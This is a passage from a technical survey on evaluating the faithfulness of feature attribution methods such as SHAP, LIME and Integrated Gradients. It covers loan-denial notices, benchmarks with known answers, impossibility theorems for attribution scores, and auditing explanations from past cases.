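| History, utilisation | 4 | **8** | 4 | 4 |

The first and last columns, which correspond to the bank's procedure and to sufficiency, favour the delinquency and the inquiries. Ranking factors by what each correction would achieve alone favours history and utilisation, but this wastes one of the two reasons, because correcting both achieves no more than correcting one. Comprehensiveness, in the third column, favours the delinquency together with one of the interacting factors. (A short history would do as well as utilisation there.)

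Correcting one factor at a time can also fail in the opposite way. Suppose the penalty of 4 applies if *either* of two factors is adverse, and both are. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so each factor gets an effect of zero and the notice may mention neither. The Shapley value gives each of them 2. Shanklin and colleagues therefore conclude that the bank needs to justify using shares of responsibility to decide what the applicant is told, but they don't propose a replacement for its ranking.

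If the purpose is to help applicants correct errors or improve their position, comprehensiveness for the whole list seems the better choice. It would find the useful pair in the first example, and in the second it would credit a notice that names both adverse factors. It should be combined with a check that each named factor adds something, because a list can score well as a whole and still contain an irrelevant factor. The law also aims to discourage discrimination. For that purpose, the worst failure is a notice that omits a protected characteristic on which the model relied, so an auditor would want to test the factors that are *not* on the list, alone and in combination.

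### What to state when reporting a criterion

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that report attribution scores. Three items cover the question: the model and output, what counts as a feature, and the baseline. Four cover the method: how it fills in missing features, its path or sampling scheme, the axioms it satisfies, and its approximation error. The last three cover the evidence: whether scrambling the model's weights or the training labels changes the scores, at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and the known weaknesses that apply.

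The item on faithfulness requires a number but not a reason for choosing the measure. This omission matters in one of the worked examples, which reports an infidelity of 0.012 for SHAP scores on a credit-risk model, under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. That is a typical error of about 0.11 on the probability scale, which could be good or useless depending on how much such noise usually changes the output. SHAP scores are also contributions relative to a baseline, whereas infidelity is defined for scores per unit of change. The example doesn't mention any conversion, so the number may not test what SHAP scores are meant to represent.

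Combining the checklist with the three-part decomposition and the reliability tests gives a fuller set of items for anyone who reports a faithfulness result:

- **Claim and use:** what a high score is supposed to mean, and why the intended user needs that claim to be true.
- **Output and features:** probability or log-odds, for which class, and how features are grouped.
- **Comparisons:** which features change, what replaces them, how many change at once, and how likely the altered inputs are in real data.
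- **Assessment and aggregation:** which response counts as success, and how results are combined over changes and over inputs.
- **Reference points:** the result for random scores, for a method that ignores the model and, where someone can compute it, for the best possible scores.
- **Stability of the verdict:** the spread across inputs, and whether the ranking survives another reasonable replacement value or number of features.

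Such a report could be short for the notice that names the delinquency and the inquiries. The claim is that correcting these two factors would help this applicant more than correcting any other two. The output is the log-odds of default, and the reference is the average of applicants just above the passing score. The only comparison resets both named factors to that reference, which lowers the log-odds by 5.5. Resetting the best pair lowers them by 7, and resetting a random pair lowers them by 6.1 on average, so the notice is worse than chance by this criterion.

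## Comparing methods where the right answer is known

When we know how a classifier uses its features, we can compare attribution scores directly with the right answer. Researchers get a known answer in three main ways, and each depends on an assumption.

The simplest way to compare attribution methods against a known answer is to use them to explain a transparent model, such as a logistic regression, whose weights anyone can read. This assumes that the scores should describe the weights.

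A second way is to build a neural network by hand, choosing every weight so that the network computes a known function. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) provide a collection of such networks, each testing one kind of behaviour. They concede that a method's results on hand-built networks may not carry over to trained ones.

The third way is to plant decisive features in artificial data and train a network on it. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), for example, pastes circles, squares and triangles onto crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books and treats the shapes as the right answer. This assumes that the network learned to use all the planted features.

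Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) show in *AttributionLab* how that assumption can fail. They trained a network to tell two images apart. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one at the top left edge, and the other had a round object in the centre and another at the lower right edge. The network classified both images correctly. When shown the objects separately, it classified every edge object correctly but did no better than chance on the central ones. Scores that highlighted both objects would have matched the planted answer but misdescribed how the network classified the images. Two training images are an extreme case, but a network trained on thousands of squares might still recognise them by their corners alone.

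### Logistic regression as the answer key

Potyka and colleagues used a transparent model, training logistic regressions on three public datasets with continuous features: image statistics from 1,372 banknotes, health measurements from 768 women with and without diabetes, and 30 measurements of cell nuclei from each of 569 breast masses. For each test input, they ordered the classifier's weights and the attribution scores from most negative to most positive and computed the rank correlation between them. They then averaged the correlations across test inputs.

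The comparison included the gradient, LIME, SHAP and SILO. SILO uses a random forest to find training examples similar to the input, then fits a linear surrogate to them.

| Dataset | Gradient | LIME | SILO | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 1.000 | 0.976 | 0.989 | 0.166 |
| Banknotes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.975 | −0.073 |
| Breast cancer | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.378 | 0.272 |

The gradient was certain to get a perfect result, because the gradient of a logistic regression is its weights multiplied by one positive number. LIME's result is also unsurprising, because a logistic regression is nearly linear over short distances, and Potyka and colleagues cite a proof that LIME's coefficients for a linear model are, on average, proportional to the partial derivatives.

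SILO's failure on the breast cancer data is more informative. For the first test case, it gave −0.583 to "worst radius", the feature with the second-largest positive weight, and +0.884 to "worst perimeter". Potyka and colleagues blame sampling noise for such errors. Correlated features may be another cause. The radius of a nucleus nearly determines its perimeter, so a surrogate fitted to real examples can shift weight from one to the other without losing much accuracy. The income-only surrogate in the lending example relied on a correlation in the same way.

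They then repeated the comparison with neural networks that had five hidden layers of eight neurons each. No weights reveal the right answer here, so they used the gradient itself as the yardstick:

| Dataset | LIME | SILO | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.256 |
| Banknotes | 0.837 | 0.640 | 0.260 |
| Breast cancer | 0.938 | 0.293 | 0.297 |

These numbers measure similarity to the gradient, which is a measure of faithfulness only if one accepts that scores should describe local sensitivity. Potyka and colleagues call it a philosophical question whether scores should represent the gradient, and they note that a low correlation is hard to interpret.

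On a laptop, the gradient took at most 0.02 milliseconds per explanation for the logistic regressions and about 0.3 milliseconds for the networks. LIME and SILO took between 9 and 33 milliseconds. SHAP took from 178 milliseconds for a network with the four banknote features to more than three seconds with the 30 breast cancer features.

### Why SHAP disagrees with the weights

Potyka and colleagues conclude that SHAP doesn't seem to capture the classifier's true behaviour at all. One reason they give is that Shapley values come from a theory about discrete players, who either join a coalition or don't, so it is unclear what the values mean for continuous features. The other is that SHAP relies heavily on sampling when features are continuous.

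A simpler explanation is that the weights measure sensitivity, while SHAP scores measure contributions (in a linear model, each weight times the feature's difference from its average). If a model has weights (3, 2, 1), an input whose features are all one unit above average has exact SHAP scores of (3, 2, 1), and an input whose features are all one unit below average has exact scores of (−3, −2, −1). The rank correlations between these scores and the weights are +1 and −1, which average to 0.

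The same cancellation happens whenever the data are symmetric around the average. Each input then has an equally likely mirror image whose scores are reversed, so the average correlation is zero however large the weights are. Real data aren't quite symmetric, and the experiment explained probabilities instead of log-odds, so we should expect values near zero but not exactly zero. The reported values of −0.073, 0.166 and 0.272 seem consistent with this.

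The scores for individual inputs fit too. In the diabetes data, body mass index has the second-largest weight, 2.855, but SHAP gave it a score of −0.006 for the first woman in the test set. That score would be correct if her body mass index was just below average.

Several checks could separate the explanations:

- **Compute the scores exactly.** Four features have only 16 subsets and eight have 256, so a program can go through all of them for the banknotes and the diabetes data. If the correlation with the weights stays low, sampling of subsets isn't the cause.
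- **Change the yardstick.** Compare the scores with each weight times the feature's distance from average. If the correlation becomes high, the scores were right about contributions.
- **Repeat the calculation.** Sampling error changes from run to run and shrinks with more samples. A mismatch between contribution and sensitivity does neither.
- **Vary the reference data.** If replacing a single average row with a sample of real rows changes the scores a lot, the baseline matters.

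Potyka and colleagues did try other settings for SHAP, and the results didn't improve, which counts a little against the sampling explanation.

Later work supplies some of the missing evidence. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* used exact SHAP scores, with no sampling, for a logistic regression that classifies film reviews from internal features of the language model GPT-2. The experiment raised each of 116 features inside the language model and measured the change in its preference for "wonderful" over "awful". The classifier's weights had a rank correlation of 0.410 with these changes when signs counted, and the exact SHAP scores had −0.054. When only size counted, SHAP did better, with 0.256 against 0.096. Exact SHAP scores and weights can therefore behave very differently. (The experiment can't tell us which of them describes the logistic regression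 better, because it measured the language model's output and not the classifier's.)

The hand-built networks in *XAI-Units* allow a more direct test. Lee and colleagues derive the right scores by setting inputs to a baseline, usually zero, so their yardstick is contribution. These are the mean squared errors for four of the networks:

| Method | Weighted sum | Conflicting features | Interacting features | Logical AND |
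|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gradient times input | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.094 |
| LIME | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.064 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.355 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.010 |

Potyka and colleagues used Kernel SHAP. On the weighted sum of ten continuous features, its error is zero to three decimal places. It can therefore find the right contributions in a linear model, even though it uses sampling and Shapley values originated in a discrete setting.

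The other columns partly support the worry about sampling. Kernel SHAP and Shapley value sampling approximate the same quantity, yet Kernel SHAP's errors are 0.470 on the conflicting features and 0.355 on the logical AND, while those of Shapley value sampling are 0.055 and 0.010. Much of that gap is presumably approximation error. So SHAP programs can be badly inaccurate on strongly nonlinear models, but the mismatch with the yardstick better explains their errors on the logistic regressions.

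### What hand-built networks reveal

The conflicting-features network in that table also shows a weakness of gradients. In this network, one feature can cancel the effect of another. For example, a patient's normal temperature suggests low risk, unless the patient recently took a fever drug. When features cancel, the gradients inside the network become zero, so gradient-based methods give both features a score of zero. In a network trained on the same task, however, Integrated Gradients had an error of only 0.060. Lee and colleagues suspect that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so fewer gradients become zero.

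Lee and colleagues used another of their networks to find a software error. Some of the network's features add the same amount to every logit, so they can't affect the probabilities and should score zero. A widely used library's version of DeepLIFT, a method that passes differences from a baseline back through the network, gave these features large scores, with an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that the library applied when explaining probabilities but not when explaining logits, the reverse of what DeepLIFT's designers recommended. Applying the step as recommended reduced the error to zero. On an ordinary network, users might have mistaken the faulty scores for a real property of the model.

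Zhang and colleagues built larger networks, including one that finds the most common colour in an image. Each image has four patches of different colours on a nearly black background. The network detects each colour, counts its pixels and applies a softmax to the counts. The correct attribution is +1 for every pixel of the most common colour, −1 for every pixel of the other three colours and 0 for the background.

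They also define what passing the test would mean. Let F be a class of models, D a dataset and M a measure of faithfulness. An attribution method A is *(γ, F)-model-agnostic faithful* if

M(A(f, D), f, D) ≥ γ for every model f in F.

One model on which the method falls below γ is enough to refute the claim, but no number of successes on individual networks proves it for a large class. For M they use the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. With scores a_j scaled to lie between −1 and 1 and right answers g_j,

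precision = Σ|a_j g_j| / Σ|a_j|, recall = Σ|a_j g_j| / Σ|g_j|, F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision falls when irrelevant pixels get high scores, and recall falls when relevant pixels get low ones. With a threshold of γ = 0.5, the results were:

| Method | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP (fast SHAP for networks) | Signs ignored | Pass |
| DeepSHAP | Positive or negative pixels separately | Fail |
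| LIME | Image divided by a recent segmentation model, SAM | Pass |
| LIME | Image divided by an older algorithm, Felzenszwalb | Fail |
| Integrated Gradients, occlusion | Black baseline | Fail |
| Integrated Gradients, occlusion | True background as baseline | Pass |
| Grad-CAM and two masking methods | Positive pixels only, blurred answer | Pass |

The baseline result is striking because the true background colour, (20, 20, 20) on a scale up to 255, looks almost the same as black. But Zhang and colleagues designed the network to respond unpredictably to any colour outside its expected set, as trained networks often do with unfamiliar inputs. Black was such a colour. (The same responses disrupted removal tests. The insertion curve's ranking of methods had a correlation of 0.02 with the true ranking, and 0.42 in a version of the network without them.)

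They conclude that DeepSHAP finds the relevant pixels but is poor at identifying whether each one raises or lowers the output. However, they ran DeepSHAP with the black baseline, so its sign errors may have the same cause as Integrated Gradients' failure.

Rankings changed from one hand-built network to the next. A second network counts white pixels and outputs the remainder when that count is divided by 30, and its true background is black. On this network, Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP had almost perfect precision and recall. IBA, a masking method, did worse than every other real method, although it had come second of eight on the positive pixels of the coloured images.

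The right answer for the colour network depends on what the scores are meant to measure. Suppose three colours have 10, 9 and 5 pixels, which gives them probabilities of 0.728, 0.268 and 0.005. By the softmax formula, the gradient of the winner's probability is +0.198 with respect to the winner's own count, −0.195 for the runner-up's and −0.004 for the third colour's. A pixel of the third colour therefore affects the winner's probability about 55 times less than a pixel of the runner-up, but the answer key gives both −1. The key is correct about the direction of each pixel's effect and about how the network compares logits, but if it were used to judge sensitivity on the probability scale, it would mark correct scores as wrong.

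### Deriving the answer from functional dependence

*Towards Rigorous Interpretations* (Afchar, Hennequin and Guigue, 2021) defines the right answer as a set of features that determines the label, rather than as scores. An input x *functionally depends* on a set of features I if every possible input with the same values for those features has the same label as x. The right answer for x is the smallest such set.

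For example, a lender might approve only applicants who have a high income and have never been bankrupt:

| Bankrupt | Income | Decision | Smallest set that settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | High | Approve | Bankruptcy and income |
| No | Low | Reject | Income |
| Yes | High | Reject | Bankruptcy |
| Yes | Low | Reject | Either one alone |

The answer varies between applicants and isn't always unique, as the last row shows. The definition is a strict form of sufficiency because the chosen features must determine the label whatever values the other features take.

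Afchar and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial tasks in which one feature settles the label of each point and 1,000 in which it can take several, with between 2 and 11 features in total. To rule out errors from training, they applied most attribution methods to the exact probabilities that generated the data. They then turned scores into sets by keeping the features whose scores passed a tuned threshold. The percentages show how often a method returned exactly the right set:

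| Method | One decisive feature | One, and the method's top feature counts | One or more decisive features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, outputs averaged over unknown features | 100 | 100 | 74.3 |
| SHAP, unknown features set to their averages | 23.1 | 37.9 | 15.7 |
| Gradient | 33.5 | 87.8 | 26.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 38.5 | 80.6 | 18.5 |
| LIME, continuous setting | 10.6 | 43.1 | 27.4 |

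The gradient usually ranked the decisive feature first, but the sizes of its scores did not reliably indicate how many features mattered. Its result therefore rises from 33.5% to 87.8% when only the top-ranked feature counts.

The first two rows bear on the dispute about SHAP. Both methods calculate Shapley values and took about five and a half minutes, so their results differ because of how they fill in unknown features. Averaging the output over real possibilities gives sensible numbers. Averaging the features first can produce an input that never occurs, such as an applicant who is half bankrupt, and the classifier's output for that input may be meaningless. Afchar and colleagues blame these unnatural inputs for the failure. The problem is much smaller for a nearly linear classifier, because its output at the average input is close to its average output.

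Functional dependence also makes it possible to check a method without knowing the right answer. If bankruptcy alone settles one applicant's label, it settles the label of every bankrupt applicant, so a correct method shouldn't need more features for the others. Exact Shapley-type averaging satisfied this condition for 79.5% of points, and SHAP with average values for 23.7%. Across methods, the share of points satisfying the condition correlated with accuracy at 0.88. But the condition is necessary for correctness, not sufficient, since a method that returns every feature for every input also satisfies it.

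Functional dependence can misdescribe a particular model. In the earlier example of two features that are always equal, the function f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 never uses x_2. But either feature determines the label on every input that occurs, so functional dependence accepts x_2 as a right answer. The definition describes what we can infer from the data, which matches what the model uses only if the possible inputs include some where the two features differ.

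### Recent rankings on tabular data

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, made contribution the yardstick, and SHAP did much better. The benchmark has 20 features, and the right score for its linear task is the size of each weight times the feature's distance from average. Five features matter and 15 are noise. Katakam trained a neural network on each task and compared the methods on inputs that the network classified correctly. The table gives the average rank correlation with the right scores:

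| Method | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 |
| Gradient times input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 |

These correlations look mediocre against a maximum of 1, which isn't a realistic target here. The 15 noise features all have a true score of exactly zero, so they tie in the true ranking. A method that gives them even slightly different scores breaks the tie and lowers its correlation. Even if it ranks the other five features perfectly, its correlation can be at most √(385/665), or about 0.76. SHAP's 0.642 on the linear task is fairly close to that maximum.

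LIME has a small lead over SHAP on the linear task but falls well behind on the other two, where a straight line fits the classifier badly. AGOP-IxG, Katakam's own method, filters the gradient through a matrix built from the gradients of the training examples, then multiplies the result by the input's distance from the average. The right scores for the nonlinear tasks also come from multiplying a gradient by the feature's value, so the comparison favours methods of this form. The right scores describe the function that generated the labels, so using them to judge the methods assumes that the trained network, which was 84% to 92% accurate, learned that function.

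A ranking can be even harder to interpret when the right answer is unknown. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compares LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation on 32 real datasets with three types of classifier. Feature ablation is occlusion with each feature's average as the baseline. The paper's main faithfulness measure perturbs features and checks whether the changes in output agree with the scores.

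They grouped the classifiers by F1 score, which here measures how well each one predicts the classes. For inputs that every classifier got right, the groups' average faithfulness was between 0.81 and 0.94 for feature ablation, between 0.28 and 0.57 for Kernel SHAP and between −0.08 and 0.28 for LIME. Pereira and colleagues point out that feature ablation and the faithfulness measure use similar perturbations, which may explain much of feature ablation's lead. The three methods scored almost the same on a second measure, which removes features in order of importance. In the largest group, feature ablation scored 0.488, Kernel SHAP 0.500 and LIME 0.495 (lower is better).

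Pereira and colleagues' results also suggest that sampling can matter in practice. Kernel SHAP and LIME each used 200 samples per explanation, although one dataset had 1,776 features. Small changes to the inputs changed Kernel SHAP's scores far more than LIME's. For a smooth classifier, such changes should barely affect the exact contributions. But two of the three classifier types were tree ensembles, whose outputs can jump, so sampling may not be the only cause.

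### Lesion outlines are not a known answer

In medical imaging, an expert's outline shows where a tumour is, but a classifier may use something else to identify it. Faithful scores may therefore be highest outside the outline, so the outline is not a reliable right answer for testing them.

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, studied this with 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients, each with a tumour of one of three types that radiologists had outlined. They trained one network in the ordinary way and another with an extra objective, which rewards heatmaps that move with the image when the program flips or crops it. The training didn't use the outlines. They then made heatmaps for both networks with Grad-CAM:

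| Measure | Ordinary training | Extra objective |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Highest-scoring pixel lies in the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Share of total score in the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The heatmaps overlapped more with the tumours, but one faithfulness test improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. The differences in the insertion and deletion areas were smaller than the variation between test groups. Because the two columns are for different networks, a change in either area may reflect how the network responds to altered images rather than how well the heatmap describes the network. The study therefore shows only that the gain in overlap is no evidence of a gain in faithfulness,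 not that faithfulness stayed the same.

Pituitary tumours show the problem most clearly. Both networks classified about 94% of them correctly, but the highest-scoring pixel was inside the tumour in only 7% of cases with ordinary training and 13% with the extra objective. Grad-CAM may have missed what the networks used, or it may have correctly shown that they used other parts of the scan. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that information outside the tumour, such as which slice of the brain the image shows, can predict the tumour type in this dataset.

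The artificial images in *XAI-Units* show that an attribution can be correct even when its overlap with the object is low. Lee and colleagues trained convolutional networks to recognise shapes on textured backgrounds. When every shape appeared equally often on every background, about 95% of the attribution fell inside the shape. When some shapes usually came with a particular background, the share dropped to about 50%, because the networks had learned to use the background as well. Someone judging by overlap alone would wrongly blame the attribution methods for this drop.

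A tumour outline can serve as the right answer only if the classifier has been shown to rely only on the tumour. One could test this by placing the same tumour in other patients' scans and in other slices, and checking whether the predicted type stays the same. If it changes, a heatmap confined to the tumour leaves out part of what the classifier uses.

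## What a user or an auditor can conclude from the scores

A doctor who sees a score of zero for the watermark on an X-ray may conclude that the model ignores watermarks. A rejected loan applicant who sees a positive score for income may conclude that earning more would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) treats such conclusions as outcomes of hypothesis tests and works out how reliable they can be when the reader sees only the scores.

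### A test that uses only the scores

Suppose the reader wants to know what happens to the output when one feature moves by up to δ from its present value and the others stay fixed. Let F_1 be the set of models whose output rises with the feature over that range, and F_0 the set of models whose output falls. The reader can use any rule h that turns the scores s(f) of a model f into a probability of answering "rises". Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

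true positive rate = the lowest value of h(s(f)) over all models f in F_1

true negative rate = the lowest value of 1 − h(s(f)) over all models f in F_0

The true positive rate and true negative rate are both worst cases over models, so a single model on which the rule fails is enough to lower a rate. A reader who always answers "rises" has a true positive rate of 1 and a true negative rate of 0. Tossing a coin gives ½ for each. The two rates add up to 1 for any rule that ignores the scores.

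The main theorem from Bilodeau and colleagues is that the scores of a complete and linear attribution method don't allow anything better:

true positive rate + true negative rate ≤ 1

The same limit holds for other pairs of behaviours, such as "rises" and "stays flat". *Linear* here means that if the model just adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function, value and baseline. SHAP (in its marginal version) and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. The theorem needs two assumptions:

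- The baseline sometimes takes values outside the range that the reader is asking about.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to contain every function that behaves in either of the two ways near the input and continues in straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size with ReLU units can represent such functions.

### Opposite models with the same score

A lending example shows how the proof works. Suppose only income affects the probability of approval. An applicant earns 50 (in thousands), the baseline income is 80, and the applicant wants to know about incomes between 45 and 55. Because no other feature matters, completeness requires income's score to equal the probability at 50 minus the probability at 80. The table gives the probabilities for four possible models. In each model, the probability changes linearly between the incomes shown.

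| Model near the applicant | 45 | 50 | 55 | 80 (baseline) | Score for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.30 | +0.20 |
| Falls | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.30 | +0.20 |
| Stays flat | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | +0.20 |
| Rises | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.70 | −0.20 |

The first three models have the same score but give different answers to the applicant's question. The first and last give the same answer and have opposite scores. The general construction is the same: keep the model fixed near the input, then bend it further away until the score takes any value one likes. (Probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, which limits the possible scores, but the argument needs only one score that both models can have.)

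Suppose the reader answers "rises" with probability q after seeing +0.20. The reader is right about the first model with probability q and about the second with probability 1 − q. The true positive rate is therefore at most q and the true negative rate at most 1 − q, so their sum is at most 1.

This result is stronger than the "no free lunch" theorem. Han and colleagues proved only that an explanation must fail in *some* neighbourhood, whereas here it fails around the input that the scores are supposed to explain.

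Bilodeau and colleagues quote an analysis of cancer trials which concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' relative risk. The theorem covers continuous features, so it doesn't strictly apply to criteria, which a trial either uses or drops. But interactions between criteria can also make this inference wrong. Suppose the output is 0 with neither of two criteria, −1 with only the first, 0 with only the second and 1 with both. The first criterion changes the output by −1 if it is added first and by +1 if it is added second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two changes, is 0. Yet dropping it from a trial that uses both changes the output from 1 to 0.

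### Very small changes

Asking about a smaller range helps a reader who has the gradient, but not one who has SHAP or Integrated Gradients. Bilodeau and colleagues consider how to distinguish models whose output changes by at most δε/2 within the range from models whose output changes by more than δε. They state that with the gradient, the rates of correctly identifying each kind of model both reach 1 when δ is small enough, but complete and linear methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients do no better than guessing however small δ is.

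The claim about the gradient relies on its local guarantee and a further condition. In the proof, δ depends on the model, but the test requires one δ for all models. A model that is flat at the input and steep just beyond it has the same gradient at the input as a constant model, so no rule based on the gradient can tell them apart. If the gradient can change by at most β per unit of distance, any δ up to ε/(2β) works, and the reader only has to check whether the gradient's absolute value exceeds ¾ε. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can still fail under this condition, because even a gradual change in the gradient can alter the output at a distant baseline.

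### Worst cases and typical models

These results are about the worst model in a large set, which ordinary training may never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues defend this worst-case standard by arguing that statisticians also require a hypothesis test to keep its error rate low whatever the truth is. That is a fair defence of the definition, but it doesn't show how often someone reading SHAP scores will be wrong. The paper offers two further pieces of evidence on that.

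The first is a calculation for very simple models with a single feature, f(x) = a · xⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. It compares the sign of the score at x = 1 with the sign of the slope there. The conclusion is that the signs differ at least a quarter of the time if the average of Xⁿ over the baseline is between ½ and 1. For example, if n = 2 and the baseline is 0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability, the score is 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 2.78, which happens 31% of the time.

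The proof also assumes that the baseline values average zero, but the statement of the result omits this condition. If the baseline is always 0.8, the score becomes 0.36a − 0.2 and the signs differ only when a is between 0.5 and 0.56, or about 2% of the time. How often the sign is misleading therefore depends heavily on the baseline.

The second piece of evidence comes from trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues took five tabular and three image datasets, trained ten networks on each and computed scores for 20 test inputs. They tested whether the scores could be used to tell if raising a feature gives a higher average output than lowering it, and if the output varies unusually strongly with the feature. They determined the correct answers by moving one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recording the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to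 guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, the average of noisy gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but on images every method was comparable to guessing.

Part of the failure on the first task probably comes from how the experiment used the scores. The rule answers "higher" if the score is above some threshold, but the sign of a contribution, unlike that of the gradient, also depends on whether the feature's value is above or below the baseline. For a linear model, dividing each score by the difference between the feature's value and the baseline would correct this. The results for Integrated Gradients fit this explanation. They were generally worse with the average input as the baseline than with the minimum of every feature, which no value can fall below. But even with the minimum they were often near guessing, so this can't be the only cause.

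Readers who know more about the model can conclude more from the scores. Suppose a lender guarantees that income always affects the probability in the same direction, whatever the other features are, but doesn't say which direction. If SHAP or Integrated Gradients uses a single baseline and gives income a non-zero score, a reader who knows whether the applicant's income is above or below the baseline can work out the direction. In the earlier loan example, income was below the baseline and had a Shapley value of −0.161, so a higher income must raise the probability. The theorem doesn't apply here because the guarantee excludes the first model in the table above, which rises and then falls.

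### Asking the model directly

The simplest way to find out whether an income of 55 would help the applicant is to enter 55 and look at the output. The first three models in the table give 0.55, 0.45 and 0.50, so one query separates them.

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a harder question, whether the output changes anywhere in a range of length δ. Assume that it either stays the same or rises by at least ε somewhere, and that it can change by at most L per unit of the feature. The reader queries n random points in the range and answers "changes" if any of them gives a higher output than the original input. The true negative rate is 1, and they give the true positive rate as

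1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

The formula follows from the limit on the slope. Around a peak of height ε, the output must stay above its original level for a distance of ε/L on each side, so each query lands there with probability 2ε/(Lδ). If the peak is at the edge of the range, only one side lies within it and the probability is half as large, a case the formula does not include.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, a random query finds a peak in the middle of the range with probability 0.4 and a peak at the edge with probability 0.2. A true positive rate of 90% therefore takes 5 random queries for a peak in the middle and 11 for a peak at the edge. If we instead divide the range into three equal parts and query the middle of each, three queries are certain to detect the change, because no point is more than 0.0084 from a query.

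The number of queries needed grows quickly when several features can change together. With ten features and the same numbers, the chance per query is 0.4¹⁰, and a true positive rate of 90% takes about 22,000 queries (the paper's estimate is roughly 20,000). If the peak is in a corner of the region, the chance falls to 0.2¹⁰ and the number rises to about 22 million. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no other way of choosing queries avoids this exponential growth in the worst case. The reader also has to know L, and can't learn it from a few queries.

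### Scores that narrow down the model

How much scores tell us depends on what we already know about the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, make this precise. They start with the set of models that fit the reader's background knowledge and the output at x. They then keep only the models that would also have received the same explanation. The explanation is *informative* if this reduces the set's Rademacher complexity,

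R_n(F) = E [ max_{f ∈ F} (1/n) · Σ_i σ_i f(x_i) ]

where x_1, …, x_n are random inputs and each σ_i is a random label of −1 or 1. The value is high if the set F contains functions flexible enough to fit pure noise.

The gradient at x is not informative if the reader knows only that the model is differentiable and has outputs between −1 and 1. Changing any such function in a tiny region around x can give it any gradient there without affecting its outputs at the other sampled points. The gradient becomes informative if the reader also knows limits on its size and on how fast it changes, like the β that the small-change test needed.

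Günther and colleagues study SHAP for decision trees. The SHAP scores at an input x depend only on the tree's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with x. A tree of unlimited depth can preserve those outputs and fit any labels elsewhere, so the scores are not informative. If the tree's depth is limited, the scores are informative given enough sampled points.

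"Informative" is a weak requirement, since any reduction in complexity meets it. An explanation that is not informative can still answer a narrow question correctly, such as what the slope is at x. The negative results therefore concern what a reader can learn from the scores about the rest of the model.

Günther and colleagues suggest that developers attach a promise of local stability to the gradient: for a stated radius r and number d, the gradients at any two points within r of the input differ by at most d times the distance between the points. Moving a feature by t, with t no larger than r, then changes the output by t times its gradient, give or take ½ · d · t². In the earlier loan example, income's gradient is +0.393 and the promise holds everywhere with d = 0.5. An applicant can therefore conclude, as they could not from the score alone, that raising income by 0.1 will raise the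 probability by between 0.0368 and 0.0418. The actual rise is 0.0375.

They argue that without such additions, explanations of individual decisions would hardly satisfy Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which gives some people affected by AI decisions a right to an explanation. They are computer scientists, and courts may read the law differently. An applicant who doesn't trust the lender's scores has no reason to trust the lender's promise of stability either, so someone must be able to check that promise.

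### Auditing from decisions and explanations

Lenders and employers often keep their models secret, so a regulator or a group of applicants may have only a set of past cases, each with its input, decision and explanation. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) work out how many such cases an auditor needs to check the explanations.

An explanation of the decision f(x) can be treated as a region R_x around the input, paired with a simple rule g_x that is supposed to imitate the classifier f inside that region. Anchors explains decisions by rules such as "income below 30 and at least one missed payment". Each rule defines a box-shaped region in which nearly all inputs should get the same decision. A gradient or a LIME surrogate implies a linear rule in some small region, though the provider may not state the region's size. SHAP doesn't fit this description,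 because it specifies neither a region nor a rule.

The *local loss* of an explanation is the share of real inputs in its region for which the rule is wrong:

L(x) = Pr[ g_x(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ ∈ R_x ]

The auditor chooses a tolerance γ, such as 0.1, and tries to estimate the share of explanations whose local loss is at least γ. How hard this is depends on the *locality* λ, the smallest share of the data that any region covers.

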